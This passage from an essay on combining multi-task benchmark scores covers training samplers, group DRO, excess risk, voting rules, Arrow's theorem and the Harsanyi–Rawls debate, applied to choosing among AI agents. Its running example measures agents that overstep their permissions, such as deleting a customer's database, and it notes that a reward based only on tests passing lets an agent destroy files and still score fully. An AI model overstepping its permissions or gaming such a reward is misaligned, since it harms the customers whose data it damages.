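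Their program estimates each source's loss from recent batches and adds a bonus that grows while a source goes unsampled, since its old estimate becomes less reliable. It then draws the next batch from the source with the highest total. This takes hardly any extra time, with 21.94 seconds per step against 21.90 for equal sampling. The method had the highest minimum accuracy in five of six main comparisons, at varying cost to the average:

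| Model and training data | Equal sampling: minimum | Equal sampling: average | New sampler: minimum | New sampler: average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics and instructions | 22.1% | 26.0% | 24.2% | 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, three puzzle tasks | 18.9% | 29.0% | 21.8% | 28.7% |
| GLM4 9B, common-sense questions | 77.9% | 84.1% | 84.9% | 87.7% |

On the puzzles, the new sampler also beat a version of Multi-Task GRPO whose minimum score was 20.9%. That version did not filter out useless prompts, a step that accounted for much of the gain in Ramesh and colleagues' own tests, so the comparison is weak evidence about the full method.

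Corrado and colleagues adjust how much an agent practices each task according to how far its score is from a target. Their program measures this gap as a fraction of the gap between random play's score and the target. It samples tasks with larger gaps more often, while a penalty for uneven sampling and a minimum share for every task keep practice from concentrating on too few tasks. In a set of six movement tasks, it was the only method tested that solved both of the hardest, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. It gave the ant 40% to 70% of the practice for the first 50 million time steps. The other methods gave the ant about 30% for most of training, and their agents made no progress on it.

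One rival method sharply cut practice on each task once the agent had solved it. The agent's performance on those tasks then collapsed, and it had to relearn them. The minimum share also matters because a task the agent now does well can become its weakest if it gets too little practice.

### Tasks that are hard for every model

An impossible task is a bigger problem for maximin in training, because the program keeps working on it. Michel and colleagues measured this when they trained one model on 39 languages. They used perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, and some languages are harder for any model to predict. Of the methods they tried, group DRO had the lowest perplexity on the worst language, 35.1 compared with 48.7 for equal weights. But when they compared the perplexity on each language with that of a model trained only on that language, group DRO's worst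 result was 287% higher, compared with 198% for equal weights. Group DRO had focused training on the languages with the highest perplexity rather than on easier ones that could have improved more.

Subtracting the single-language model's loss before choosing the weights reduced the worst figure to 169%, but it required training 39 extra models. He, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Multi-Task Learning with Excess Risks*, propose a cheaper way to do the same kind of correction. They weight tasks by excess risk:

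excess risk = current loss − lowest achievable loss.

Suppose many of the answers used to grade one task are wrong, so its loss is 0.9 and no model could get it below 0.8. A second task has a loss of 0.5 that training could reduce to 0.1. Group DRO gives more weight to the first task, whereas excess-risk weighting gives more weight to the second, because its excess risk is 0.4, compared with 0.1 for the first.

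The lowest achievable loss is usually unknown, so He and colleagues estimate the excess risk from the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. For each parameter, the program squares the current gradient and divides it by the square root of the sum of that parameter's squared gradients so far. It adds the results across parameters and uses the total in the same kind of exponential weight update as group DRO. Tasks with different kinds of loss can have very different totals, so the program also divides each total by its starting value.

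However, a small gradient can also mean that the model is stuck. If a model fails every attempt at a task, its GRPO gradient is zero, and the task would look finished under this estimate. Corrado and colleagues avoid a similar mistake when they set target scores. They normally use the best score seen so far, but for tasks with a clear definition of success, they use the theoretical maximum until the agent succeeds more than half the time.

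Excess risk, like minimax regret, can be low even when the result is poor. If no available training can improve an agent's score of 26 on permissions, its excess risk on that task is zero.

### Tasks that belong to no group

A training program cannot shift weight to a task outside its groups. Ramesh and colleagues state that their method aims for robustness only within the training mix, and Sagawa and colleagues left changes beyond the chosen groups to later work. If the company trained an agent on code repair, test writing, web research and data entry, the weakest of those four would improve, but the agent could get worse at staying within its permissions without any effect on the task weights.

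The company would need to make permissions a group of its own, with enough varied cases that the model can't just memorise them. Pooling permissions cases with others can hide a low score in training, just as it can under maximin. The groups don't have to be perfect, since Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO could maintain high worst-group accuracy with imperfectly specified ones.

It would also need a way to detect violations. If the reward depends only on whether the repaired code passes its tests, an agent can delete a customer's files during the repair and still receive the full reward. Sorting prompts by difficulty would not help, because the program would count such a case as solved.

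## Choosing by ranks and votes

Averages and worst-case rules both have to compare a score on one task with a score on another. Rank-based rules avoid this by using only the order of the agents on each task. They come from social choice theory, the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision. Each task counts as a voter, each agent is a candidate, and a ballot lists the agents from best to worst. The company's five tasks give these ballots:

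| Tasks | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code repair, test writing | B | C | A |
| Web research, data entry | C | A | B |
| Permissions | A | B | C |

### The Borda count

The Borda count, which dates from 1781, gives an agent one point per task for each rival it beats there:

| | Code repair | Test writing | Web research | Data entry | Permissions | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
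| **Agent A** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| **Candidate B** | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| **Candidate C** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |

C wins, although it has the lowest mean of the three and scores only 10 on permissions. Ranks discard the size of each lead, so C's two-point lead over A in data entry and A's 56-point lead over C on permissions each earn one Borda point. C could drop to zero on permissions without losing a Borda point, because it is already last there.

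Many benchmarks report the same information as a mean win rate, the chance that an agent beats a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen task. Each agent here has ten such comparisons, so the win rates are 40% for A, 50% for B and 60% for C. Without ties, the mean win rate always ranks agents in the same order as the Borda count.

The company could protect itself by giving the permissions task more weight. If the other four tasks share the rest equally, A replaces C as the Borda winner once permissions has more than a third of the weight. Under the mean, A needed only about 27% to win.

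### When a third agent changes the order of two

With A included, C leads B by six points to five. If the company retires A and has to choose between B and C, B wins because it beats C on code repair, test writing and permissions, even though neither agent's scores have changed.

The Borda count therefore violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the condition that the order of two agents must not depend on which other agents are listed. A affected the order of B and C by ranking between them in web research and data entry, which raised C's lead over B on each of those tasks from one point to two. On each of the other three tasks, A ranked above or below both, so B's lead over C stayed at one point.

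Adding an agent can do the same. If B's developer also enters an older version that scores one point lower than B on every task, the Borda totals become 10 for B, 8 for C, 7 for A and 5 for the older version. B now wins, although nobody has learned anything new about B or C.

### Majority cycles

Pairwise majority satisfies IIA because it compares only two agents at a time. One agent beats another if it scores higher on more tasks. In the company's table, C beats A by four tasks to one, A beats B by three to two, and B beats C by three to two. Every agent loses to one of the others, so pairwise majority cannot rank the three.

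The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. An agent that beats every rival is called a Condorcet winner, and the company has none. If it replaced its agent whenever a challenger was better on most tasks, each replacement would look like an improvement, but the company could go from A to C, from C to B and from B back to A.

Researchers have proposed many ways to choose a winner despite cycles. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, put together eight rank-based rules for benchmarks. On the company's table they give these results:

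| Rule | What it rewards | Chosen agent |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Most first places | B and C tie |
| Borda | Most rivals beaten, added over tasks | C |
| Dowdall | 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third | C |
| Threshold | Fewest last places | C |
| Baldwin | Surviving as the agent with the lowest Borda count drops out, round after round | B |
| Condorcet | Beating every rival | None |
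| Copeland | Most pairwise wins minus losses | All three tie |
| Minimax | Smallest worst defeat | B and C tie |

None of these rules picks A outright, though A is the only agent without a collapse. The threshold rule's result is the most surprising, because Rofin and colleagues recommend the rule to users who want few tasks with low performance. The rule counts last places, and C has one while A and B each have two. This count treats losing by two points the same as losing by 56.

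The choice of rule also changed the rankings on real leaderboards. On GLUE, a suite of language-understanding tests, the human baseline ranked 15th by mean score but second under plurality and Dowdall, because people did best on several of the tasks. On SuperGLUE, a harder successor, the human baseline came first under plurality, Dowdall and Copeland, while the mean and the Borda count put a language model first. SuperGLUE had no Condorcet winner with equal task weights, and only ten of its 22 systems could become one under any other weights.

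### Kemeny's rule and maximal lotteries

Kemeny's rule chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise results on individual tasks. With three agents and five tasks, the company has 15 such results. The ranking C, A, B contradicts six of them, and so does B, C, A. The other four rankings contradict between seven and nine, so the first two tie under Kemeny's rule.

When the majority results form no cycle, the majority ranking is the Kemeny ranking. Otherwise, finding the Kemeny ranking can be slow, because ten agents have about 3.6 million possible rankings and twenty have more than two quintillion. Rofin and colleagues left out the Kemeny rule for this reason.

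Lanctot and colleagues recommend a different rule, maximal lotteries, which gives each agent a probability of being chosen. It starts from the margins, meaning the number of tasks on which one agent beats another minus the number on which it loses:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Agent A** | 0 | +1 | −3 |
| **Candidate B** | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| **Candidate C** | +3 | −1 | 0 |

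These margins define a game in which two players each choose an agent, and each player's payoff is their agent's margin over the other's. A maximal lottery is a random mix of agents that does not lose on average to any agent or other mix. Like Nash averaging, it is an equilibrium of a zero-sum game, but here both players choose agents and the payoffs come from ranks.

If the mix names A, B and C with probabilities *a*, *b* and *c*, its average margin against each agent must be at least zero:

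- against A: 3*c* − *b* ≥ 0
- against B: *a* − *c* ≥ 0
- against C: *b* − 3*a* ≥ 0.

The first two conditions mean *b* is at most 3*c* and *c* is at most *a*, so *b* is at most 3*a*. The third means *b* is at least 3*a*. Therefore *b* = 3*a* and *c* = *a*, and since the probabilities add up to 1, the lottery is 1/5 for A, 3/5 for B and 1/5 for C. B gets the highest probability because it beats C, and C is an attractive choice given its win over A, the largest margin in the table.

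Lanctot and colleagues favour maximal lotteries because they have three useful properties:

- If a Condorcet winner exists, the lottery chooses it with certainty.
- Near-copies of an agent do not change the outcome for the others. The older version of B, which changed the Borda winner, gets a probability of zero and leaves the other three probabilities as they were.
- If two separate sets of tasks have the same winner, that agent also wins when the sets are combined.

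No rule can guarantee both the first and third properties without using chance. In the researchers' comparison, the Borda count has only the third property and Kemeny's rule has only the first. Maximal lotteries are also much faster to compute than Kemeny's rule.

These properties don't address the collapse on permissions, since a company that followed the lottery would have a four in five chance of deploying B or C. The probabilities can also jump after a small change in one score. If A's data-entry score fell from 66 to 63, A would score below B on that task. B would then beat both A and C by three tasks to two, so the lottery would choose B with certainty.

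### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that such trade-offs are unavoidable. Zhang and Hardt restate the theorem for benchmarks with at least three tasks and three models. No rule that turns rankings on tasks into an overall ranking can meet all four of these conditions:

- **Universality:** the rule produces an overall ranking from every possible combination of task rankings.
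- **Pareto efficiency:** an agent that does better than another on every task ranks above it overall.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA):** the order of two agents depends only on how the tasks rank those two.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no single task whose ranking always determines the overall ranking.

The Borda count violates IIA, and pairwise majority violates universality because it can produce a cycle, which is not a ranking. A rule can also violate non-dictatorship, and the company would need such a rule to keep A using pairwise majority. C beats A on every task except permissions, so A can beat C only if permissions has more than half the total weight. The overall ranking is then the same as the permissions ranking, regardless of the results on the other four tasks.

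The theorem doesn't apply to the mean of unscaled scores, because the mean uses more than ranks. The mean satisfies IIA, since adding a third agent doesn't change the other agents' means, but it makes sense only if points on different tasks are comparable.

### How often rankings change

Arrow's theorem shows only that a rank-based rule must fail for some set of rankings, which might never occur in practice. Zhang and Hardt therefore measured how easily existing leaderboards could change. They took eleven benchmarks that rank models by win rate and re-ranked the top fifth of each leaderboard on its own. They then used an algorithm to search the remaining models for a set that would change that order most when added. On more than half the benchmarks, at least one top model could move by half the length of the ranking or more.

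They compared this sensitivity with the diversity of each suite, meaning how much its tasks disagree about the order of the models. More diverse suites were more sensitive. The correlation was 0.61 when they measured sensitivity by the share of pairs that changed order, and 0.50 when they used the largest move by any one model. For seven benchmarks that average scores, where the irrelevant change was adding random labels as described earlier, the correlations were 0.96 and 0.77.

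A suite that repeats one task a hundred times gives a perfectly stable ranking, but it measures only one thing. When agents rank differently on different tasks, the overall order depends on how the rule combines the results, and a small change can alter it. People who select agents usually want a varied suite, so they should expect close rankings to be fragile.

The search looked for the most disruptive additions, so its results overstate what happens as a leaderboard grows normally. Rofin and colleagues ran a milder test. They started with two random systems, added the others one at a time in random order, and counted how often a newcomer changed the order of the first two. The averages over 50 runs were:

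| Rule | GLUE, 30 systems | SuperGLUE, 22 systems |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mean score | 0 | 0 |
| Copeland | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Minimax | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Plurality | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| Borda | 8.0 | 5.4 |
| Dowdall | 9.1 | 4.2 |

Even with random additions, the Borda count changed its mind often. Copeland and minimax, which build on pairwise majorities, did so much less.

### When majority voting works

*Beyond Arrow* starts from the fact that real rankings are not arbitrary. If some combinations of rankings never arise, universality can be dropped, and pairwise majority can then meet all the other conditions. Gordienko and colleagues looked for such cases in data on 23 language models across the 57 subjects of MMLU, a suite of school and professional questions. Within each subject, they used metrics rather than tasks as the voters, including accuracy, running time and output length.

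Majority votes across metrics produced cycles. On formal logic, GPT-4 was the most accurate of three models, Qwen1.5 was the fastest, and GPT-3.5 gave the shortest outputs. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three metrics, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. A cycle appeared in 51 of the 57 subjects for at least one choice of three metrics. With Borda rankings, adding one model reversed the order of two others in 44 subjects. On world history, for example, adding Llama-2 put GPT-3.5 ahead of Claude 3 Opus, although Llama-2 was less accurate than all 15 models already in the ranking.

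Cycles cannot occur when the rankings are single-peaked. This means that the models can be placed on one line so that each ranking puts models lower the further they are from its top model on either side. If the line runs from small to large models, for example, a ranking by speed might peak at the small end and a ranking by accuracy at the large end. With an odd number of single-peaked rankings, pairwise majority always produces an overall ranking.

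Rankings of three agents are single-peaked exactly when at least one agent never comes last. In the company's table, each agent comes last on some task, so the rankings are not single-peaked and this condition does not rule out a cycle.

Gordienko and colleagues tested this and two related conditions on 83 sets of models and 42 sets of metrics. Pairwise majority produced a ranking in 93.65% of the resulting cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. This is compatible with cycles in 51 subjects, because a subject counted towards the 51 if even one choice of metrics and models produced a cycle. The rate depended strongly on the metrics:

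| Three metrics used as voters | Cases where majority voting gives a ranking |
|---|---:|
| Three measures of accuracy | 100.00% |
| Two of accuracy, one of efficiency | 99.94% |
| One of accuracy, two of efficiency | 80.84% |

Three measures of accuracy are nearly redundant, so their agreement is not surprising. Code repair and keeping to permissions have much less in common. The high overall rate is therefore weak evidence about a suite of varied agent tasks, and Zhang and Hardt found the most instability in suites of that kind. The same test on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning data, gave more mixed results. Majority voting produced a full ranking on 40 datasets, and a Condorcet winner but no full ranking on another 21.

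For the remaining cases, Gordienko and colleagues suggest a shortlist: the smallest group of models in which every member beats every model outside it. This worked on 18 of the 19 remaining datasets. The user then chooses from the shortlist by whatever matters most for the application. The company's shortlist would contain all three agents, so the votes alone would not settle the choice. If staying within permissions is the company's priority, it would choose A.

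### Votes on Atari games and language models

Lanctot and colleagues applied nine voting rules to the same Atari and AgentBench data on which they had tested Nash averaging. The eight Atari agents finished in a different order in each of the 54 games, but the agent Rainbow came first under all nine rules and was a Condorcet winner. Nash averaging had left it in a four-way tie. When they added a human and a random player, the order of the original eight stayed almost the same under every voting rule.

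The rules disagreed mainly about A3C, an agent trained by a different kind of method from the other seven. It came second under plurality because it won many games outright, but it was fourth or fifth under most of the other rules. A buyer who saw only one ranking would not know that A3C's results were so uneven.

On AgentBench, GPT-4 was the Condorcet winner among 25 language models and came first under all the voting rules. The researchers also used maximal lotteries to rank all the models, removing the winner or winners of each round and running the lottery again on the rest. Each of the first six rounds had a clear winner. In the seventh, the lottery divided its probability mainly between ChatGLM (0.56) and the model listed as t-bison-001 (0.43). The overall benchmark scores of t-bison-001 and the sixth-placed model, text-davinci-002, differed by only 0.07. But text-davinci-002 beat each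 remaining model on more tasks than it lost, which the benchmark score did not show.

These results show voting under ideal conditions, since each table has one agent that beats every other by majority, and any rule that respects pairwise majorities must choose it. An automated search is more likely to produce candidates that gain on some cases and lose on others, like Wang and colleagues' sixteen agents. The choice of voting rule matters more for such candidates.

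When the rules disagree, it is hard to tell which is right because there is usually no correct ranking to check them against. Lanctot and colleagues partly tested the rules using Diplomacy, a board game for seven players. They ranked human players using about 28,000 games and measured how well each ranking predicted the results of 3,000 other games. Copeland's rule had the lowest error and did better than Elo ratings, while the Borda count did worse than Elo. These results come from people playing against each other, so they may not apply to agents that work on separate tasks.

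### What ranks do well

Ranking the agents on each task lets a buyer combine seconds, success rates and Elo ratings without converting them to a common scale, provided it is clear whether higher or lower is better for each measure. Lanctot and colleagues could use raw Atari scores for the voting rules, but not for Nash averaging.

Ranks also limit the influence of extreme scores. Under the Borda count, MuZero's very high score in Beam Rider would earn at most one point for each rival, the same as a narrow win. If candidate B scored 1,000 on code repair because of a grading error, its mean would rise by about 180 points, but its Borda count would not change.

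Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues argue in *ONEBench to Test Them All* (2024) that ranks carry over to new tests better than scores do. They cite earlier research in which models' accuracy changed from one test set to another but their order stayed much the same. They accept that converting scores to ranks loses information, but consider this worthwhile because prompts and other details of a test make scores noisy.

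Their argument is stronger when the agents' scores are far apart than when they are close. Suppose A and C have true scores of 66 and 68 on a task with 50 test cases. If a tie counts as half a win, C will beat A in about 58% of such tests. A difference of this size barely changes the mean, but the Borda count gives a full point to whichever agent comes out ahead. C's lead over A in the example depends on four of these narrow wins.

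Pairwise rules make missing scores easier to handle because they can compare two agents on the tasks both have attempted. Rofin and colleagues deleted scores at random from GLUE and SuperGLUE and found that the top seven changed less under Copeland's rule than under the mean. In safety tests, however, an agent that nobody has tested on permissions cannot lose a comparison there, so leaving out a bad result could improve its rank.

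Ghosh and colleagues go further by treating every test case as a voter. They fit a statistical model that estimates each agent's strength from its rankings on individual cases. With up to 95% of the results missing, the overall ranking still correlated strongly with the ranking by mean score. Because they used mean scores as the standard, this shows that ranks can substitute for means when data are scarce, but not that selecting by rank yields better agents.

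Letting cases vote also makes the size of a loss count again. When each case is either a pass or a fail, an agent beats a rival on each case that it passes and the rival fails, so its wins minus its losses equal its total passes minus the rival's. Pairwise majority over pass-or-fail cases therefore ranks agents by total passes, as the mean over all cases does, and cannot produce a cycle. If each of the company's tasks had 100 such cases, A would pass 330, B 350 and C 282. B would win, and changing the voters from tasks to cases would move C from first to last.

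### Ranks on current leaderboards

MTEB is a benchmark for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers that a search program can compare. Gordienko and colleagues cite it as an example of the growing use of the Borda count. Ranks suit this benchmark because its tasks are so varied. The paper *MMTEB* describes an expanded version with over 1,000 languages and more than 500 tasks, including document retrieval, code retrieval and instruction following.

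HELM, a family of leaderboards from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), has moved the other way, from win rates to mean scores, at least on its newer leaderboards. In 2024 Zhang and Hardt used HELM as their main example of ranking by win rate. But Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) compares models by mean score, and so does CRFM's leaderboard for long documents from September 2025. Neither announcement explains the choice. One practical advantage of the mean is that it satisfies IIA. Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* lists HELM as in maintenance mode since June 1, 2026.

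The results for long documents show how much this choice can matter. Stanford CRFM tested eleven models on five tasks with 100 cases each. Calculating Borda counts from its published scores, with half a point for a tie, gives a different order below first place:

| Model | Mean score | Place by mean | Borda count, out of 50 | Place by Borda |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.588 | 1 | 46 | 1 |
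| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.530 | 2 | 32.5 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.527 | 3 | 35 | 3 |
| Palmyra X5 | 0.525 | 4 | 33.5 | 4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.519 | 5 | 36 | 2 |

GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 4 Maverick swap second and fifth place. GPT-4.1 mini leads by 0.04 and 0.09 on two question-answering tasks. Maverick wins the pairwise vote three tasks to two, leading by 0.07 on questions about novels, 0.007 on finding repeated requests in a long conversation, and 0.001 on summaries. The 0.001 lead decides that vote, though it is almost certainly noise with only 100 cases per task.

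## What each rule assumes about comparing tasks

Unlike the Borda count, the mean takes full account of how far one agent outscores another on a task. Whether a rule should do so depends on what the scores measure. In the 1970s, economists studying how to judge a society from its members' well-being worked out how the choice of rule depends on which comparisons between the numbers are meaningful. Their theorems apply to a score table if we replace people with tasks, possible states of society with agents, and well-being with scores.

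Sen (1977), in *On Weights and Measures*, treats the conditions that economists place on such rules as limits on what information the rules may use. This suggests testing a rule by transforming the scores in a way that preserves everything meaningful about them. If the ranking changes, the rule relies on something the scores do not measure.

Here is the test on the company's table, with three ways of rewriting the scores:

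| Change to the scores | Mean picks | Minimum picks | Geometric mean picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | B | A | A |
| Add 60 to every permissions score | B | C | B |
| On every task, count each point above 66 as a tenth of a point | A | A | A |
| Multiply every permissions score by 10 | A | C | A |

Adding 60 to the scores on one task moves its zero point, and multiplying them by 10 changes its unit. Shrinking the points above 66 changes some of the differences between scores but keeps all 15 scores in the same order.

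### When only the order means anything

None of these changes alters the order of the agents on any task, so the Borda count picks C every time. If that order is the only meaningful information, all three changes are legitimate, yet each of the three rules in the table picks a different agent after at least one of them. A more sophisticated formula would not help, because Arrow's theorem then applies.

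Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, credit Sen with showing in 1970 that Arrow's conclusion still holds when each task has its own scale of the kind used for temperature. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and units, but they agree on whether one gap is twice another. With such scales, the company could say that A's lead over B on permissions is 2.5 times B's lead over C there, but it could not compare either lead with a gap in code repair.

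d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, give the reason. Independence of irrelevant alternatives lets the rule use only two agents' scores at a time, and comparing gaps on one task takes at least three scores. If the zero and unit are arbitrary, A's 66 and B's 26 could just as well be 98 and 97, so only their order is left.

Rescaling each task's scores to run from 0 to 1 before averaging avoids this result by giving up independence, which is why dropping C changed the order of A and B.

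### When differences are comparable

Now suppose that a point is worth the same on every task, but each task's zero point is arbitrary. The company can then conclude that B's 32-point gain on code repair is smaller than its 40-point loss on permissions, but not that a score of 26 on permissions is worse than a score of 64 on web research.

d'Aspremont and Gevers prove that ranking by the total, and so by the mean, is the only rule that can rank the agents in every possible table and meet these four conditions:

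- **Independence:** the order of two agents depends only on the scores of those two.
- **Strong Pareto:** an agent that scores at least as high as another on every task ranks at least as high, and ranks strictly higher if it also beats the other on some task.
- **Anonymity:** exchanging the scores of two tasks, for all agents at once, does not change the ranking.
- **Comparable differences:** adding a different constant to each task's scores, or multiplying all scores by the same positive number, does not change the ranking.

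The theorem assumes at least three possible agents. Its proof, adapted from the mathematician John Milnor, reduces the scores of any two agents with equal totals to the same list of numbers. For example, agent X scores 70, 50 and 30, and agent Y scores 40, 50 and 60, so both total 150.

1. The first three conditions together mean that rearranging one agent's scores makes it neither better nor worse. Sorting gives X (30, 50, 70) and Y (40, 50, 60).
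2. Subtracting the lower score in each position from both agents only moves the zeros. This leaves X (0, 0, 10) and Y (10, 0, 0).
3. Sorting again gives (0, 0, 10) for both, so X and Y tie.

If one agent had a higher total, strong Pareto would put it ahead.

The company might well reject anonymity for its raw scores, because anonymity would mean that a 26 on permissions is no worse than a 26 on data entry. It could first convert every score into a common unit of value, as the weights in a weighted mean do. The theorem then supports adding the converted scores, but it doesn't provide the conversion rates.

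### When levels are comparable

The company might instead know that 26 on permissions is worse than 64 on web research, but not how much worse. It could then apply any increasing function to the scores, as long as it used the same one on every task. Shrinking the points above 66, for example, changes the agent with the highest mean from B to A, but no such function can change which agent has the highest minimum.

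For this case d'Aspremont and Gevers prove that leximin, the version of maximin that breaks ties, is the only rule that meets independence, strong Pareto, anonymity and three further conditions:

- **Comparable levels:** applying the same strictly increasing function to every score does not change the ranking.
- **Separability:** if all agents tie on a task, the score at which they tie does not affect the ranking.
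- **Minimal equity:** the rule is not leximax, which compares the highest scores first and then the next highest.

Plain maximin also needs only comparable levels, but the ties it allows violate strong Pareto.

The other conditions leave only two options, so even a condition that looks as weak as minimal equity is enough to decide between them. Suppose that X and Y differ on just two tasks, where X scores 40 and 60 and Y scores 39 and 100. In conflicts like this, the rule must either always favour the agent that is better on the weaker task or always favour the other agent. Minimal equity excludes the second option, so X wins, even though it leads by only one point on the first task and trails by 40 on the second. The 40-point gap doesn't outweigh the one-point gap because the size of a gap has no meaning here.

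Hammond (1979), in *Equity in Two Person Situations*, shows that a rule that settles every two-person conflict this way must settle larger conflicts the same way, given independence and no restriction on the possible scores. Sen, in *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics*, shows how this happens, using a third option between the other two:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
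| **X** | 12 | 50 | 50 |
| **Z** | 11 | 90 | 50 |
| **Y** | 10 | 90 | 90 |

X and Z tie on task 3, and X is better on the weaker of the other two tasks, so X ranks at least as high as Z. Z and Y tie on task 2, and by the same reasoning Z ranks at least as high as Y. So X ranks at least as high as Y, even though Y scores 40 points higher on two tasks and only two points lower on the third. By independence, this holds even if nobody builds Z. In a suite of fifty tasks, a chain of 49 such steps would let a tiny lead on one task outweigh large deficits on all the others.

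Sen finds the two-person principle appealing when nobody can compare gains and losses, but doubts that one person's interests should override those of a billion others. For the same reasons, a developer could accept leximin for two tasks but reject it for fifty.

### When each task has its own unit

Some measures have a true zero but no common unit, such as seconds of running time and pages of output. Welsch's *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices* calls an environmental index meaningful only if its ordering does not depend on the units. Multiplying the permissions scores by 10 changes the company's rankings by both mean and minimum. The mean then ranks the three agents in the same order as the permissions task.

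Changing a task's unit doesn't change how the geometric mean ranks agents. Multiplying a task's scores by 10 adds the same constant to all their logarithms, which only moves their zero point. The proof about totals therefore applies to the logarithms of positive scores, and ranking by the sum of these logarithms is the same as ranking by the geometric mean. Among rules that handle every table of positive scores, only the geometric mean meets independence, strong Pareto and anonymity while ignoring each task's unit.

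This depends on a real zero. D'Aspremont and Gevers also consider separate units with a shared but arbitrary zero, and show that this is no better than having no comparisons between people.

Even when scores have a real zero, the agent that the geometric mean favors can depend on whether the scores measure success or failure. If the company's scores are success rates, it could report failure rates instead, so that A's 66 becomes 34 and B's 98 becomes 2. The geometric means of the failure rates are 34 for A, 13.1 for B and 39.4 for C. Lower is now better, so B wins, whereas A wins on success rates. The arithmetic mean picks B either way. Before using a geometric mean, the company would have to decide whether it cares about halving failures or doubling successes.

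### Harsanyi against Rawls

If both levels and differences are comparable across tasks, the theorems allow the mean, leximin and the average of an agent's few lowest scores, and they don't determine which to use. The best-known argument about this choice is between the economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls.

Both imagine people choosing the rules of their society without knowing what place they will have in it. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, gives the chooser an equal chance of being each of its *n* members. If the members' levels of well-being are *u*(1) to *u*(*n*), the chooser's expected well-being is

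*u*(1)/*n* + *u*(2)/*n* + … + *u*(*n*)/*n*,

which is the average. A rational chooser who maximises expected well-being therefore prefers the society with the highest average.

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, argues that the choosers have no basis for any probabilities, including equal ones, and would protect the worst position. Rawls calls maximin an unusual rule and names three features of a situation that make it plausible:

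1. The chooser cannot estimate the probabilities, or can do so only very insecurely.
2. The chooser cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The other options could lead to outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

Harsanyi objects that maximin leads to absurd choices in ordinary life. A New Yorker choosing between a poor job at home and an excellent one in Chicago would have to take the poor one, because the plane to Chicago might crash. Following maximin also amounts to acting as if the worst outcome were nearly certain, so the rule does not avoid probabilities. As a moral principle, it would require giving the only dose of an antibiotic to a patient dying of cancer, who would gain a few months, rather than to one who would recover fully.

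Rawls replied that maximin is meant for the basic institutions of a society, not for a doctor's decisions. Harsanyi answered that a health service dividing its budget between hundreds of thousands of patients faces the same choice. This seems right insofar as the objection is about how much each patient benefits, which does not depend on the number of patients. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), Rawls also calls maximin as a standard of fairness and maximin as a rule for uncertain choices "two very different things".

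That distinction matters for agents because tasks are not people. A code-repair task has no well-being, and choosing an agent that is bad at it is not unfair to the task. If the same programmers use an agent for code repair and test writing, a gain on one can compensate them for a loss on the other. The moral argument applies when each task stands for a different group of users, as with the 39 languages Michel and colleagues used to train a model. A low score means speakers of one language get poor service, and better results in another language do not help them. The argument can also apply when a task stands for a kind of harm, such as damage to customers' data.

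The argument about risk doesn't need such groups, but it does need Rawls's three features. The first probably holds for permissions, because the company cannot say how often an agent will be in a position to do serious damage. The third also holds if a deleted database could ruin the company. The second is doubtful, because 32 extra points on code repair would be valuable. A's score of 66 is also a poor guarantee if it means A oversteps its permissions in a third of the test cases.

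### Comparing 32 points with 40

The company cannot tell from the scores alone whether gaining 32 points on code repair outweighs losing 40 on permissions. It also needs to know how often each kind of job comes up and how much harm a failure does. Suppose the scores are success rates, and each month the agent gets 1,000 repairs and 100 jobs that test its permissions. If the company chose B instead of A, it would have 320 fewer failed repairs a month and 40 more cases of the agent overstepping its permissions.

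If a failed repair costs $40 of a programmer's time, B saves $12,800 a month on repairs. Considering only these two tasks, B is better if the average overstep costs less than $320. Most oversteps might cost nothing, but if one in 2,000 deletes a database, at a cost of $1 million, the average is $500 and A is better. If one in 5,000 does, the average is $200 and B is better. Even at the higher rate, B's extra oversteps would cause a deletion only about once every four years, so the company would take a long time to learn from its own records which rate is right. Incident reports from other users of similar agents would be more informative than a more precise permissions score.

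Managers may also disagree about how bad a deletion would be. Harsanyi measures how much something matters to people by the risks they will take for it. If managers would accept a 1-in-10,000 chance of a deletion to avoid one failed repair, a deletion matters to them at most 10,000 times as much as that repair. Rawls objected that such choices reveal attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance. Harsanyi replied that people accept bad odds because they want the prize so much. Sen's criticism is different: numbers built from choices between gambles are suited to addition from the start. The company can use these numbers to see how its managers weigh deletions against failed repairs, but adding them does not prove that averaging is fair to the customers.

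The company may not need an exact rate. *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* (Sen, 1970) studies cases between full comparability and none. If a point on permissions is worth *k* times a point on any other task, the break-even weights worked out earlier, about 27% for B and 3.4% for C, mean that A beats B when *k* is above 1.5 and beats C when *k* is above 1/7. B beats C for every positive *k*, because it leads C by 16 points on permissions and by 52 points in total on the other four tasks.

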